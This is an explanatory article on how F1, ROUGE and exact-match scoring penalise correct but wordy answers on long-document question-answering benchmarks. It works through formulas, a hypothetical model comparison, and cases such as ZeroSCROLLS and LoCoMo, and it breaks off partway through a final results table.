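# How ignoring the requested answer format distorts language models' scores on long-document tasks

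## Long-document tasks and the metrics that score them

A long-document task gives a language model a text of several thousand words or more, up to a whole book, and asks for something that depends on it, such as the answer to a question about a novel. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are collections of such tasks, each with a scoring rule. Many of these benchmarks request an answer of a few words and score it by how many words it shares with a reference answer that a human annotator wrote or approved. A model that gives the right answer in a full sentence can therefore lose most of the marks. Its score reflects both what it understood and how closely it followed the format instruction, and readers can't separate the two from the score alone.

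### What a model reads and what it has to produce

*The NarrativeQA Reading Comprehension Challenge* (Kočiský, Schwarz and colleagues, 2017) introduces its dataset with a typical question about the film script of *Ghostbusters II*, "How is Oscar related to Dana?" The model receives the entire script, and the reference answer is "her son". In the relevant scene, a man makes faces at a baby in a buggy and compliments Ms. Barrett on her good-looking kid, so the model has to infer the relation. Evaluators now usually add a format instruction, a part of the prompt that describes the answer they want. For NarrativeQA, *ZeroSCROLLS* (Shaham, Ivgi and colleagues, 2023) includes an instruction to answer concisely, "using a single phrase if possible", and without explanation.

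NarrativeQA has 46,765 question-answer pairs about 1,567 stories, half of them books and half film scripts. Crowdworkers wrote the questions and answers from Wikipedia plot summaries without seeing the stories, and other workers then wrote a second reference answer for each question. Answers average 4.73 tokens (here, roughly words). Evaluators can also test models on the summaries alone, which are about 650 tokens each, but scores from that setting don't measure performance on long documents.

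Qasper is a set of 5,049 questions about research papers on natural language processing. In *A Dataset of Information-Seeking Questions and Answers Anchored in Research Papers*, Dasigi, Lo and colleagues (2021) recruited people who work in the field to write the questions after reading only a paper's title and abstract. A separate group read the full papers and answered the questions. The guidelines asked for concise answers, but those copied from the paper still average 14.4 words, and those in the annotator's own words average 15.6. About a quarter of the reference answers are just "yes", "no" or a mark that the paper does not contain the answer.

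*MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) chains simple questions from older datasets into harder ones that need two to four facts. Answering "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" requires knowing that he died in Belfast, that Belfast is in Northern Ireland, and that Northern Ireland uses the "pound sterling". Crowdworkers wrote the combined questions, but each reference answer comes from the last simple question in the chain, so the answers are short, as they were in the older datasets. The input is 20 Wikipedia paragraphs.

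How long the inputs are depends on who repackaged the dataset. The three main collections are *SCROLLS* (2022), its successor ZeroSCROLLS, and the bilingual suite that Bai, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *LongBench*, assembled. Their average input lengths, in words, are:

| Dataset | *SCROLLS* | Shaham and colleagues | Bai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA | 51,653 | 49,384 | 18,409 |
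| Qasper | 3,629 | 3,531 | 3,619 |
| MuSiQue | not included | 1,749 | 11,214 |

The original MuSiQue is barely a long-document task. Bai and colleagues made it one by replacing its paragraphs with complete Wikipedia passages and adding irrelevant passages up to a maximum length.

### Why the references are short

Short answers are cheap to collect and easy to score. Much of this work was modeled on *SQuAD*, a reading test on single Wikipedia paragraphs, for which Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) told crowdworkers to highlight the smallest piece of text that answered the question. When they gathered extra answers for the test questions, they recommended a pace of five questions in two minutes at $9 an hour, or about six cents an answer. They also noted that a program can check a highlighted phrase much more easily than a free-form reply. Bai and colleagues also wanted easy scoring, so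 they asked three doctoral students to write questions with answers as definitive as possible.

Kočiský and colleagues allowed one-word and one-phrase answers not only for convenience but also because a full sentence often sounds artificial in reply to a factual question. They also asked annotators to leave out unnecessary information.

Different people are also supposed to give similar answers when the answers are short, but the evidence is mixed. Evaluators can test this by scoring one person's answer against another's as if a model had produced it. On the F1 scale defined below, Rajpurkar and colleagues measured human performance at 86.8 out of 100 for phrases highlighted in the text. Shaham and colleagues measured 67.7 on their Qasper questions and only 58.2 on NarrativeQA, although NarrativeQA answers are shorter. The datasets also differ in difficulty, so the comparison is rough, but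 copying answers from the text seems to matter at least as much for agreement as keeping them short. A model that scores 60 on NarrativeQA is therefore about as close to the reference as a second person would be.

### From fine-tuned models to chat models

For some years the short references caused few problems, because models learned the answer style along with the task. *SCROLLS* gathered seven long-text datasets, each with its own training examples, and researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of their model on each one, meaning they continued its training on those examples. NarrativeQA alone has 32,747 training pairs. A model trained on thousands of four- or five-word answers produces answers of that length without being asked. The inputs in *SCROLLS* contained no format instruction, only the question, then two line breaks, then the document. A low score therefore usually meant that the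 model had the content wrong or had chosen other words for it. Surplus words, those in the answer but not in the reference, were a minor problem.

General chat models lack that protection because their users type a request and expect a reply without training the model first. Shaham and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark to match. They kept six of the seven datasets, added four (MuSiQue among them), limited each to 500 test examples and dropped the training data. The evaluation is zero-shot, meaning that the prompt contains no worked examples either, so the only guide to the desired format is a sentence or two of instruction. For chat models, which are built for conversation, they added the line forbidding explanations.

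The question-answering datasets kept a metric suited to models trained to give short answers, although the models being tested had now only been asked for them. Shaham and colleagues warned that word-overlap scores can be low when an answer is equivalent to the reference but differs in length, and they found that GPT-4 often gave correct answers in the wrong format.

### The metrics

Scoring code first normalises the answer and the reference so that trivial differences do not count. It converts both to lower case, deletes punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and collapses repeated spaces, so "Her son." becomes "her son". Papers sometimes describe deleting the articles as removing stopwords, but that term normally covers many more common words than the three the usual code removes. Shaham and colleagues also convert accented and other non-English characters to plain ones. Synonyms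 such as "child" and "son" still count as different words after normalisation.

Let *a* be the number of words in the normalised answer, *r* the number in the normalised reference, and *m* the number they share, counting a repeated word only as often as it occurs in both. The metrics are then:

- **Exact match** = 1 if the two normalised texts are identical, otherwise 0.
- **Precision** = *m* / *a*, the share of the answer's words found in the reference.
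- **Recall** = *m* / *r*, the share of the reference's words found in the answer.
- **F1** = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which simplifies to 2*m* / (*a* + *r*). It is 0 when the two share no word.
- **Substring match** = 1 if the whole reference appears somewhere in the answer, otherwise 0.
- **ROUGE-1** and **ROUGE-2** = the same calculation as F1, with single words for ROUGE-1 and pairs of neighbouring words for ROUGE-2.
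- **ROUGE-L** = 2*l* / (*a* + *r*), where *l* is the length of the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

In an example from Trivedi and colleagues, the metrics score the same answer differently. The reference is "Barack Obama" and the answer is "President Barack Obama". Two of the answer's three words match, so precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8. Exact match is 0 and substring match is 1. Only some of the metrics depend on word order. With "pound sterling" as the reference, the answer "sterling pound" has an F1 of 1, but a ROUGE-2 of 0 and a ROUGE-L of 0.5.

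F1, precision, recall and the ROUGE family are token-overlap metrics, which count the words or word sequences an output shares with a reference. F1 became the default for question answering, and *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad comparison of models, listed it as the accuracy measure for that task. ROUGE is mainly used for summaries, which *SCROLLS* scores with the geometric mean of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L. Kočiský and colleagues scored NarrativeQA with ROUGE-L and two overlap measures from machine translation, BLEU and Meteor, and *SCROLLS* later introduced F1 for it. Two papers can therefore both report a "NarrativeQA" score on a scale of 0 to 100 but use different metrics.

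Even the way answers are normalised before scoring can change a score. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) gives an F1 of 0.40 for "The country is Sweden" against the reference "Sweden". This counts "the" as a word; removing articles, as is standard, would raise the F1 to 0.50.

When a question has several references, the code scores the answer against each of them and keeps the best result:

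score = max over *j* of F1(answer, reference *j*)

It then averages these best scores over all questions and multiplies by 100. Taking the best score helps an answer that uses one annotator's wording and not another's. It helps a long answer much less, because the additional references are usually short too, as their annotators had the same instructions.

### Long, disobedient or wrong

A model can get a low F1 score because it gave a wrong answer, a long answer when the prompt didn't mention length, or a long answer when the prompt asked for a short one. People discussing benchmark results often don't distinguish between these causes.

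If the prompt contains only the *Ghostbusters II* script and the question, "Oscar is Dana's son" is a good reply. An evaluator who wanted a phrase is at fault for not requesting one. If the prompt also says "using a single phrase if possible", the same reply is format non-compliance, because it is correct but is a full sentence. "Her nephew" would follow the format but be false.

F1 can score a false answer higher than a correct one. Against the reference "her son", the false answer "her nephew" scores 0.50 because it shares the word "her". The correct answer "Oscar is Dana's son" scores 0.33, whether or not the prompt contained a format instruction.

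It is not always clear whether a long answer violates the requested format. The words "if possible" in a prompt leave the model some room. The Qasper prompt by Shaham and colleagues permits "a single phrase or sentence", so a model that replies with one full sentence has complied but may still lose marks against a three-word reference. A long answer can also be wrong, and shortening it would not correct it. An evaluator needs the prompt and the answer as well as the score to tell these cases apart.

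### Which benchmarks still count shared words

Token-overlap metrics are still used in 2026 largely because researchers keep reusing the older datasets. Bai and colleagues score eight of their 21 datasets by F1, including NarrativeQA, Qasper and MuSiQue, and six more by ROUGE-L. In November 2026 *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026), a paper on discarding part of what a model stores about its input to save memory, still used the English part of Bai and colleagues' suite with those metrics. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) scored NarrativeQA by ROUGE-L. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) scored MuSiQue more strictly, by exact match against the dataset's list of accepted answers, so an answer with one extra word scores zero. Its training data include 1,024 of MuSiQue's simple questions with their short answers, which presumably teach the models the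 expected form, much as fine-tuning used to.

Other papers mix scoring methods within a single results table. *InfoMem* (2026) uses F1 for questions over inputs of 262,000 tokens, but scores two other benchmarks with a model judge, a language model that decides whether an answer agrees with the reference. *Learning What Not to Forget* (2026) uses F1 for LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, and a judge for the similar LongMemEval. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) reports both F1 and a judge's score for the same answers, which is more informative than either alone.

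Several benchmarks have stopped using token overlap to score some or all of their questions. *HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) moved NarrativeQA to a model judge and scores shorter factual questions by substring match. It kept ROUGE for one set of questions about novels because the answers are mostly names. Version 1.1 of MMLongBench, which tests models on long documents that include images, introduced model judges for its document questions (*Training Long-Context Vision-Language Models Effectively with Generalization Beyond 128K Context*, 2026). *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* dropped F1 for all its question-answering benchmarks because the score varied with how wordy the answers were.

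Another solution is to offer fixed choices. LongBench v2 consists of 503 multiple-choice questions on inputs of 8,000 to 2 million words, according to *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (2026). *LongBench Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also makes its question-answering tasks multiple choice. It uses substring match for tasks with a single correct answer that the model cannot copy from the text, and keeps ROUGE-L only as half of the score for summaries.

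## How surplus words lower the score of a correct answer

### The penalty for one answer

An answer that contains every word of the reference has a recall of 1, so any marks it loses under F1 come from precision. As before, *r* is the number of words in the reference, *a* the number in the answer and *m* the number they share, and F1 = 2*m* / (*a* + *r*). When the answer contains the whole reference, *m* equals *r*:

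F1 = 2*r* / (*a* + *r*)

Such an answer has *a* − *r* surplus words. Calling that number *x* and dividing through by 2*r* gives

F1 = 1 / (1 + *x* / (2*r*))

The score therefore depends only on the ratio of surplus words to reference words. It falls to one half when the ratio is two, and to one third when it is four.

| Surplus words | 1-word reference | 2-word reference | 5-word reference | 10-word reference |
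|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 28 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.42 |

For the two-word reference, these rows correspond to answers of 2, 6, 12 and 30 words. Ten surplus words, about what it takes to turn a phrase into a sentence, lower the score by 71 points out of 100 when the reference has two words and by 33 when it has ten.

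The first surplus words lower the score the most. If the reference answer is two words long, the first surplus word takes away 20 points and the eleventh only 2. A model that cuts its answers from 30 words to 12 gains 16 points, and cutting them further to 2 adds another 71. Shortening a wordy model's answers only somewhat can therefore leave most of the penalty in place.

*Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023) includes an example in which GPT-3.5 was asked where the band One Direction are from. The reference answer was "London, England". GPT-3.5 correctly began "One Direction are from London, England", which on its own would score 2 × 2 / (6 + 2) = 0.50. It then added that the band is from Mullingar, and the whole reply scored 0.36, which is what the formula gives for nine words. The wrong answer "Manchester, England" would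 also score 0.50, because one of its two words matches.

Sometimes the surplus words that lower a score make the answer better. *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck et al., 2022) discusses a question about why Warsaw's flora is so rich in species. The reference answer is the single word "location". One system answered "the location of Warsaw within the border region of several big floral regions", which is more useful to someone asking the question, but its F1 was 0.14.

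Correct answers often get low scores. For *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness*, graduate students checked 1,200 responses from four models and judged 961 of them correct. Of those, 448 had an F1 of 0.3 or less. Some used a synonym or read an ambiguous question differently, but the most common reason was that the answer was more elaborate than the reference, such as "yes, he is member of the band" where the reference was "yes". The models were reading a handful of Wikipedia passages rather than whole books, but the F1 formula does not include the length of the input.

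Some researchers count an answer as correct only if its score reaches a threshold, so a long answer can fail however accurate it is. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a study of methods for detecting invented answers, examined the common practice of setting the threshold at a ROUGE-L of 0.3. When an answer contains all the reference words in order, its ROUGE-L equals its F1, so the table also applies to ROUGE-L. With a two-word reference, such an answer passes at 11 words and fails at 12. In the study's data for the model Mistral, responses of more than 100 tokens always fell below the threshold, whether or not they were right. By the formula, a 100-word answer could pass only if the reference had at least 18 words.

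In practice, shortening an answer also removes some of the words that matched the reference. *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025) measured ROUGE-L precision and recall separately for ten models under various prompts meant to limit length. Under one of them, Llama-2-13B's precision rose from 19.5 to 30.7 while its recall fell from 56.9 to 48.6. The relative gain in precision was much larger than the relative loss in recall, as one would expect if most of the deleted words were surplus.

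### What counts as a surplus word

The F1 formula counts words after normalisation, so the score depends on which words the code deletes first. Deleting "the" from the short answer "The country is Sweden" raises its score by ten points. The effect is much smaller in long answers. For example, deleting three articles from a 30-word answer to a question with a two-word reference raises F1 by about one point.

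The scoring code in *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models* (Shiono, Miyawaki and colleagues, 2025) deletes articles and also the word "answer", which models often write as a label. "Answer: Sweden" scores 0.67 under the usual rules and 1 under theirs. Their code also replaces hyphens with spaces, whereas the usual code deletes them. The usual code turns the reference "second-largest", one of the sample answers that Rajpurkar and colleagues list for SQuAD, into "secondlargest". A model that writes "second largest" then scores 0 because neither word matches.

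Apostrophes can also lower the score of a correct answer. Bulian and colleagues give an example in which the reference is "Napoleon's" and the answer "Napoleon" gets an F1 of 0, even though it contains no surplus words. An evaluator who attributes every point lost by a correct answer to its length will overestimate the effect of ignoring the requested format.

### Exact match and one-word references

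A single surplus word lowers an exact-match score from 1 to 0 unless normalisation removes the word, and further words have no effect. In *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness*, 22% of the responses that people judged correct were exact matches. The metric gave credit to only one wrong response out of 239.

F1 penalizes surplus words most when the reference is a single word, such as "yes", "no" or "unanswerable". Such references make up about a quarter of Qasper, where the others average about 15 words, and Dasigi and colleagues score them all with the same F1. If a model adds ten surplus words to every correct answer, it scores 0.17 on a one-word reference and 0.75 on a 15-word one. The one-word questions would then account for roughly half of the total loss in score. This estimate treats all the other references as 15 words long. Many are surely shorter, so the real share is probably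 lower.

A one-word reference also leaves no room for partial credit. An answer that says the same thing in other words scores 0, however short or long it is. *Tomayto, Tomahto* gives the example of a question asking whether Tesla graduated from the university. The reference is "no", and the answer "He never graduated from the university" scores 0. *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), which used Qasper to test a method for answering questions about research papers, points out that "true" scores 0 against "yes".

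Some scoring scripts are stricter still. HotpotQA is a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. Its script, *hotpot_evaluate_v1.py*, gives an F1 of 0 when the reference is "yes", "no" or "noanswer" and the normalised answer is not identical to it. "Yes, both are American" therefore scores 0 against "yes", instead of 0.40 under the usual formula. The rule sensibly prevents "yes and no" from earning half marks, but it turns F1 into exact match for these questions. PyTerrier, a software library for search experiments, includes a copy of the rule in its own F1.

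Benchmarks with unanswerable questions often do the same for abstentions. *Know What You Don't Know* (2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, in which a model scores 1 for abstaining on an unanswerable question and 0 for any other response. A system that always abstained would have reached an F1 of 48.9 on the test set, compared with 66.3 for the best model at the time, so these questions strongly affect the overall score. *BOS Summary* (2026) follows a similar rule for QuAC, a set of conversational questions. If at least half of the annotators marked a question as unanswerable, the model must abstain to get any credit.

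A chat model may well abstain in its own words, such as "The paper does not mention the language of the captions." Plain F1 scores this sentence 0 against the reference "unanswerable". Detecting that an answer is missing from a long document is hard, yet the correct response gets the same score as a made-up language would.

### Summaries can also be too short

Once a short answer contains the reference, adding words cannot raise its score. More words can still raise a summary's score, because the reference may have hundreds of words and no model matches them all. A summary that consists entirely of reference words but is half as long as the reference has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, which gives a ROUGE-1 of 2 × 0.5 / (0.5 + 1) = 0.67.

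If *m* of the *a* words in an answer match an *r*-word reference, the answer's ROUGE-1 F1 score is 2*m* / (*a* + *r*). Adding a word with chance *p* of matching a reference word not yet matched changes the expected score to 2(*m* + *p*) / (*a* + *r* + 1). This is higher exactly when *p* is greater than *m* / (*a* + *r*), which is half the current score. At a score of 0.25, for example, another word raises the expected score only if its chance of matching is above one in eight. Early words in a summary usually meet this condition and later ones usually don't, so the score rises with length, peaks and then falls.

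Several experiments have found such a peak. *Discrete Optimization for Unsupervised Sentence Summarization with Word-Level Extraction* (2020) used a baseline that only copies the first few words of a text as its headline. Its ROUGE F1 was highest at about 18 words, where ROUGE-1 was 4.2 points higher than at the customary eight. For longer summaries by language models, *An Empirical Comparison of Text Summarization* (2025) found that ROUGE-1 was highest at 100 tokens, while a model judge's ratings kept rising up to 150.

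Sun, Shapira and colleagues (2019), in *How to Compare Summarizers without Target Length?*, proposed dividing a system's ROUGE score by the score of a random system whose summaries have the same average length. *Discrete Optimization* recommends reporting average summary length and comparing only systems whose summaries are similar in length.

With very long inputs, writing too little may be a bigger problem than writing too much. *Gavel* (2026) tested summaries of legal cases and found that every model wrote much less than humans did for cases of 256,000 and 512,000 tokens. It scored the summaries with a checklist of facts instead of ROUGE, and recall dropped as the cases grew longer while precision held steady or rose. On the shorter cases, GPT-5 wrote more than the humans did, often over 900 words. A benchmark that averages question answering and summaries can therefore penalise the same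 model for writing too much on some tasks and too little on others.

### From one answer to a benchmark average

A published score averages over right and wrong answers, and over answers in the requested format and answers outside it. Four quantities are enough for a simple model of that average:

- *c* is the share of questions the model answers correctly.
- *k* is the share of those correct answers that have the requested format.
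- *v* is the mean F1 of correct answers that are too long.
- *w* is the mean F1 of wrong answers.

If a correct answer in the requested format scores 1, the average is

*S* = *c*[*k* + (1 − *k*)*v*] + (1 − *c*)*w*

The part in square brackets is the average mark for a correct answer. Only *c* measures how often the model is right.

*Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness* reports a mean F1 of 0.45 for correct responses and 0.10 for wrong ones. Since 22% of the correct responses were exact matches and scored 1, the other 78% must have averaged about 0.29. This is almost the same as the 0.286 that a 12-word answer scores when it contains both words of a two-word reference, although the 78% also include synonyms and other mismatches.

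In a hypothetical comparison, Model B is right more often than Model A but usually writes a sentence, while Model A nearly always keeps to the format. For both, *v* is 0.286 and *w* is 0.05.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Share correct, *c* | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Share of correct answers in the requested format, *k* | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| Average mark for a correct answer | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| Benchmark score, *S* | 0.60 | 0.41 |

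Model A scores 18 points higher than model B, although B answers 15 more questions in every hundred correctly. Even if B answered every question correctly, it would score only 0.54, still below A. If B followed the format as often as A does, with the same share of correct answers as now, it would score 0.74.

A difference of that size is plausible. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* reports that GPT-4o-mini's F1 on questions about long conversations was 18.7, 36.1 and 52.9 under three different answering prompts. The paper attributes the whole 34-point difference to wordiness. A new prompt might also change how often the model is right, but that probably doesn't explain most of the gap.

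### When the less accurate model scores higher

Let *q* stand for the average mark for a correct answer, *k* + (1 − *k*)*v*. The formula then becomes *S* = *w* + *c*(*q* − *w*). If *w* is the same for both models and below both values of *q*, model A scores higher than the more accurate model B when

*c*<sub>B</sub> / *c*<sub>A</sub> < (*q*<sub>A</sub> − *w*) / (*q*<sub>B</sub> − *w*)

Model A scores higher than the more accurate model B when the ratio of B's accuracy to A's is smaller than the ratio of A's marks per correct answer to B's. In the invented case, the first ratio is 1.25 and the second is 1.88. B would overtake A once about 70% of its correct answers were in the requested format.

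If two models have the same *k*, *v* and *w*, wordiness shrinks the lead of the one that is right more often but does not reverse their ranking. With *k* at 0.35 for both A and B, B would lead by 7 points, compared with 14 if both always followed the format. A smaller lead is harder to tell from chance on a benchmark of a few hundred questions.

Reference length also matters. Suppose the same two models take a benchmark with 15-word references and B's long answers still have ten surplus words. Then *v* is 0.75, A scores 0.61 and B scores 0.64, which is the right order. With exact match, *v* and *w* are both 0, so the score is *c* × *k*, or 0.57 for A and 0.26 for B.

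### Where the formula is too simple

Correct answers in the requested format average less than 1 in practice, since even people word their answers differently. Dasigi and colleagues measured human performance on Qasper at an F1 of 60.9. Some of those answers were wrong, so this figure understates what a correct short answer would earn. If 0.6 replaces 1 in the invented case, A still leads, but only by 6 points (0.37 to 0.31). Much of the apparent format penalty in the simple version may therefore be missing from real scores, because short answers lose marks too.

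The value of *v* can also differ between models. With a two-word reference, a model that adds 28 words has a *v* of 0.13, less than half that of a model that adds ten. An evaluator cannot work out *v* from a model's average answer length, because answers with the same average length can have different average scores. With the same reference, complete answers of 6 and 30 words average 0.31, while two complete answers of 18 words score 0.20 each.

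Wrong answers also vary in score. A short one can score highly if it shares most of its words with the reference. For example, Bulian and colleagues report a score of 0.84 for "P is not equal to NP" against "NP is not equal to co-NP". A long wrong answer usually scores lower, and since wrong answers tend to be longer, *w* may vary with a model's style.

The formula also sorts answers into right and wrong, while F1 gives partial scores. Those partial scores don't reliably measure how correct an answer is. When Bulian and colleagues had people compare thousands of SQuAD answers with their references, a sizeable share of the answers at every level of F1 above zero were as good as the reference. An answer that scores 0.6 is therefore not twice as correct as one that scores 0.3, and a model that is right three times out of four can average 0.41, as model B does.

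## Comparisons between models that the format penalty changed

The clearest case of long answers changing a ranking comes from ZeroSCROLLS in 2023. GPT-4 had the highest average over the benchmark's ten tasks, but models with lower averages beat it on three question-answering tasks. When Shaham and colleagues read and marked the answers themselves, GPT-4 came out ahead on two of the three.

### The ZeroSCROLLS tasks and scores

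Every ZeroSCROLLS prompt begins with an instruction that describes the task and the expected answer format. The document comes next, followed by the question if there is one.

| Task | Input | Requested answer | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovReport | Government report | One-page summary | ROUGE |
| SummScreenFD | Script of a TV episode | One-paragraph summary | ROUGE |
| QMSum | Meeting transcript and query | One or more sentences | ROUGE |
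| SQuALITY | Story and question | A paragraph | ROUGE |
| Qasper | Research paper and question | A phrase or sentence, or "unanswerable" | F1 |
| NarrativeQA | Book or film script and question | A phrase | F1 |
| QuALITY | Story and question with four options | A letter | Accuracy |
| MuSiQue | Wikipedia paragraphs and question | A phrase, or "unanswerable" | F1 |
| SpaceDigest | Hotel reviews | Percentage that are positive | Closeness to the true percentage |
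| BookSumSort | Shuffled chapter summaries | Numbers in the right order | Share of pairs in the right order |

Only Qasper, NarrativeQA and MuSiQue use F1 to compare a few free words with a reference. The other short answers are a letter, a percentage or a list of numbers, which a program can usually find inside a longer reply. GPT-4's surprising losses were all on the three F1 tasks:

| Task | Rival | Rival's F1 | GPT-4's F1 | Ahead in hand-marking |
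|---|---|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA | Claude | 32.6 | 27.6 | GPT-4 |
| Qasper | Flan-UL2 | 56.9 | 50.7 | GPT-4 |
| MuSiQue | Flan-UL2 | 51.3 | 41.1 | Flan-UL2, by less than under F1 |

Claude was Anthropic's chat model, and GPT-4 was OpenAI's. Flan-UL2 is an open model that Google fine-tuned on a large collection of instruction tasks, many with short answers.

For the last column, Shaham and colleagues took 100 questions from each dataset and marked both models' answers as right or wrong, ignoring their form. With only 100 questions per dataset, a lead of a few points could be chance. But the results shifted in GPT-4's favour on all three datasets, which is good evidence that F1 had exaggerated the rivals' leads.

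A further check looked at the form of 200 NarrativeQA answers from each model, whether or not the content was right. The prompt had asked for a single phrase if possible. Claude complied in 191 cases and GPT-4 in only 71. GPT-4's other answers were usually complete sentences.

These shares, 96% and 36%, are almost the same as those of the invented models A and B in the previous section. With the other values from that example, GPT-4 would have had to be right about 1.9 times as often as Claude to match its F1. If even short correct answers average an F1 of only 0.6, it would have had to be right about 1.5 times as often. Applied to the published scores, the first set of values implies that GPT-4 was right on 46% of the questions and Claude on 30%, and the second implies 65% and 52%. These estimates are rough, partly because the format check also covered wrong answers, but both put GPT-4 ahead,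 as the hand-marking did.

Models other than GPT-4 also had format problems. Claude wrote long answers for QMSum, Flan-UL2 wrote long summaries of TV episodes, and every model's summaries of government reports were too short.

### Other reasons for GPT-4's low scores

GPT-4 lost points on NarrativeQA both for long answers and for declining to answer. In 30 of the 200 cases it replied that it could not answer because the text did not contain the answer, while Claude did so in 5. Both models could read only about 8,000 tokens at a time, so Shaham and colleagues cut the stories to fit and added a note that the rest was missing. The average story has over 49,000 words, so the models typically received about an eighth of it. Declining was often sensible, but it earns nothing under F1 when the reference is a phrase from the story.

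GPT-4 declined to answer 12.5 percentage points more often than Claude. If it had answered those questions as well as the rest, its average would have risen by about 4 points, most of the 5-point gap. If it declined only where it could only have guessed, answering would have added less than one point. The second case is probably closer to the truth, since GPT-4 cited the missing text as its reason for declining.

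However, GPT-4's refusals can't explain why F1 and the hand-marking disagreed, because a refusal presumably counts as wrong in both. A long correct answer lowers only the F1, so the difference in format better explains the reversal, even if refusals account for part of the gap in F1.

The two models also had different prompts. Both prompts told the model not to explain its answer, but Claude's prompt for the question-answering tasks also asked it to put its final answer between a pair of tags, as Anthropic's documentation recommended. This could have helped Claude by leading it to give shorter answers and by allowing a program to discard everything outside the tags before scoring.

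In the instructions published with their code, Shaham and colleagues tell users whose prompts end with an opening tag to keep only the text before the closing tag. These instructions are for people submitting new results and don't establish how the team processed its own Claude answers, but the scores suggest that it removed the tags. The usual normalisation deletes angle brackets without leaving a space, so "her son" between two tags named "answer" would become "answerher sonanswer" and score 0 against "her son". Claude could hardly have had the higher F1 if many of its answers had been scored with the tags.

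The counts of 191 and 71 compliant answers therefore depend on the prompts as well as the models, and possibly on a cleaning step that GPT-4 did not get. They don't show that Claude was better at following the same instruction. GPT-4 might have closed some of the gap if its prompt had also asked for tags.

On MuSiQue, Flan-UL2 stayed ahead even when the markers ignored format, so F1 exaggerated its lead but didn't change the order. The lead was exaggerated partly because 100 of the 500 questions are unanswerable, and a model that abstains in its own words scores zero on F1 for those questions. Flan-UL2 may also have had an advantage unrelated to format, because its training data included SQuAD, one of the datasets that supplied MuSiQue's simple questions.

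### Long conversations and copied scores

Research on memory systems now has the same problem. These systems store a model's past conversations and fetch parts of them to answer questions. Many papers test them on LoCoMo, which has ten long conversations, each spread over 19 to 32 sessions. Its questions are about facts from the speakers' lives, and researchers often report F1.

GPT-4o-mini's three F1 scores in the previous section come from this benchmark. In that test, from *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems*, the model read the full conversation without any memory system, under these prompts:

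| Answering prompt | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| From the paper on SimpleMem, a memory system | 18.7 |
| From the paper that introduced LoCoMo | 36.1 |
| Written to produce terse answers | 52.9 |

Suppose one team uses the first prompt and another uses the third. If the prompts do not change how often the model is right, the second team's average mark for a correct answer is nearly three times the first team's. The second team's system could then score higher even if the first team's system were right twice as often.

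The range of 34 points is also large compared with the differences that memory researchers try to measure. When the same paper compared ten methods on LoCoMo with a model judge, their scores ran from 45.0 to 66.5, a range of about 22 points. The comparison is rough because judge scores and F1 are on different scales. Still, a researcher who sees a 20-point lead in F1 can't assume the memory system produced it.

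The choice of metric can affect scores as much as the prompt does. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) scored one set of LoCoMo answers with both F1 and a model judge. The answers came from Nous, a memory system that stores probabilities for facts about people, such as where someone works. Averaged over four types of question, the judge's score was 27.5 points higher than F1 (59.97 versus 32.45).

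| Question type | Questions | F1 | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-hop (one fact) | 841 | 44.66 | 63.50 |
| Multi-hop (several facts) | 282 | 23.48 | 55.32 |
| Temporal | 321 | 51.10 | 58.57 |
| Open-domain (such as personality and habits) | 96 | 10.54 | 62.50 |

The average gives each question type equal weight, although the open-domain type has the largest gap and the fewest questions. Weighting by the number of questions reduces the gap to about 21 points. Open-domain questions are by far the system's weakest type under F1 but its second best under the judge.

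Surplus words explain only part of this gap, because the judge was also instructed to accept any wording with the right key facts. It may have accepted wrong answers too. For the open-domain questions, the text that Nous retrieved contained less than half of the reference words on average, so Singh concludes that the judge gave credit for answers that the retrieved text didn't support. The true accuracy is probably between the two scores.

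Such gaps are a particular problem in tables that copy rival systems' results from earlier papers, because each copied number depends on the prompt, model and metric of the original experiment. Singh copies the F1 scores of three rivals from the paper on A-MEM, the strongest of them. Those systems used GPT-4o-mini, whereas Nous used Gemini 2.5 Flash and had a separate answering prompt for each question type. He calls the comparison indicative and leaves a matched rerun for later. He also omits two well-known systems, Zep and Mem0, because their published scores come from a lenient judge.

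An earlier version of the paper labelled the judge's scores for Nous as "F1". A-MEM's copied F1 scores average 32.4 over the four question types, the same as the true F1 of Nous, so the wrong label would have made a tie look like a lead of more than 27 points. Readers could not have found the mistake from the table, because both columns would have been labelled F1 and run from 0 to 100.

### Comparisons that gave the same order

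Other comparisons kept the same order when the metric changed. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* compares two ways of answering a question about a research paper. In the full-context setting, the model reads the relevant paper along with ten others. In the retrieval setting, the model reads only three paragraphs, which a search program picks from the same eleven papers. One version of this setting adds the titles and abstracts of the papers those paragraphs come from. GPT-5 scored each answer 0, 0.5 or 1.

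The paper reports that the settings rank in the same order under F1 and the judge. Its results for the 38 answerable questions mostly support this. The table gives scores out of 100 and uses the better of the two retrieval versions for each metric.

| Model | F1, full context | F1, retrieval | Judge, full context | Judge, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
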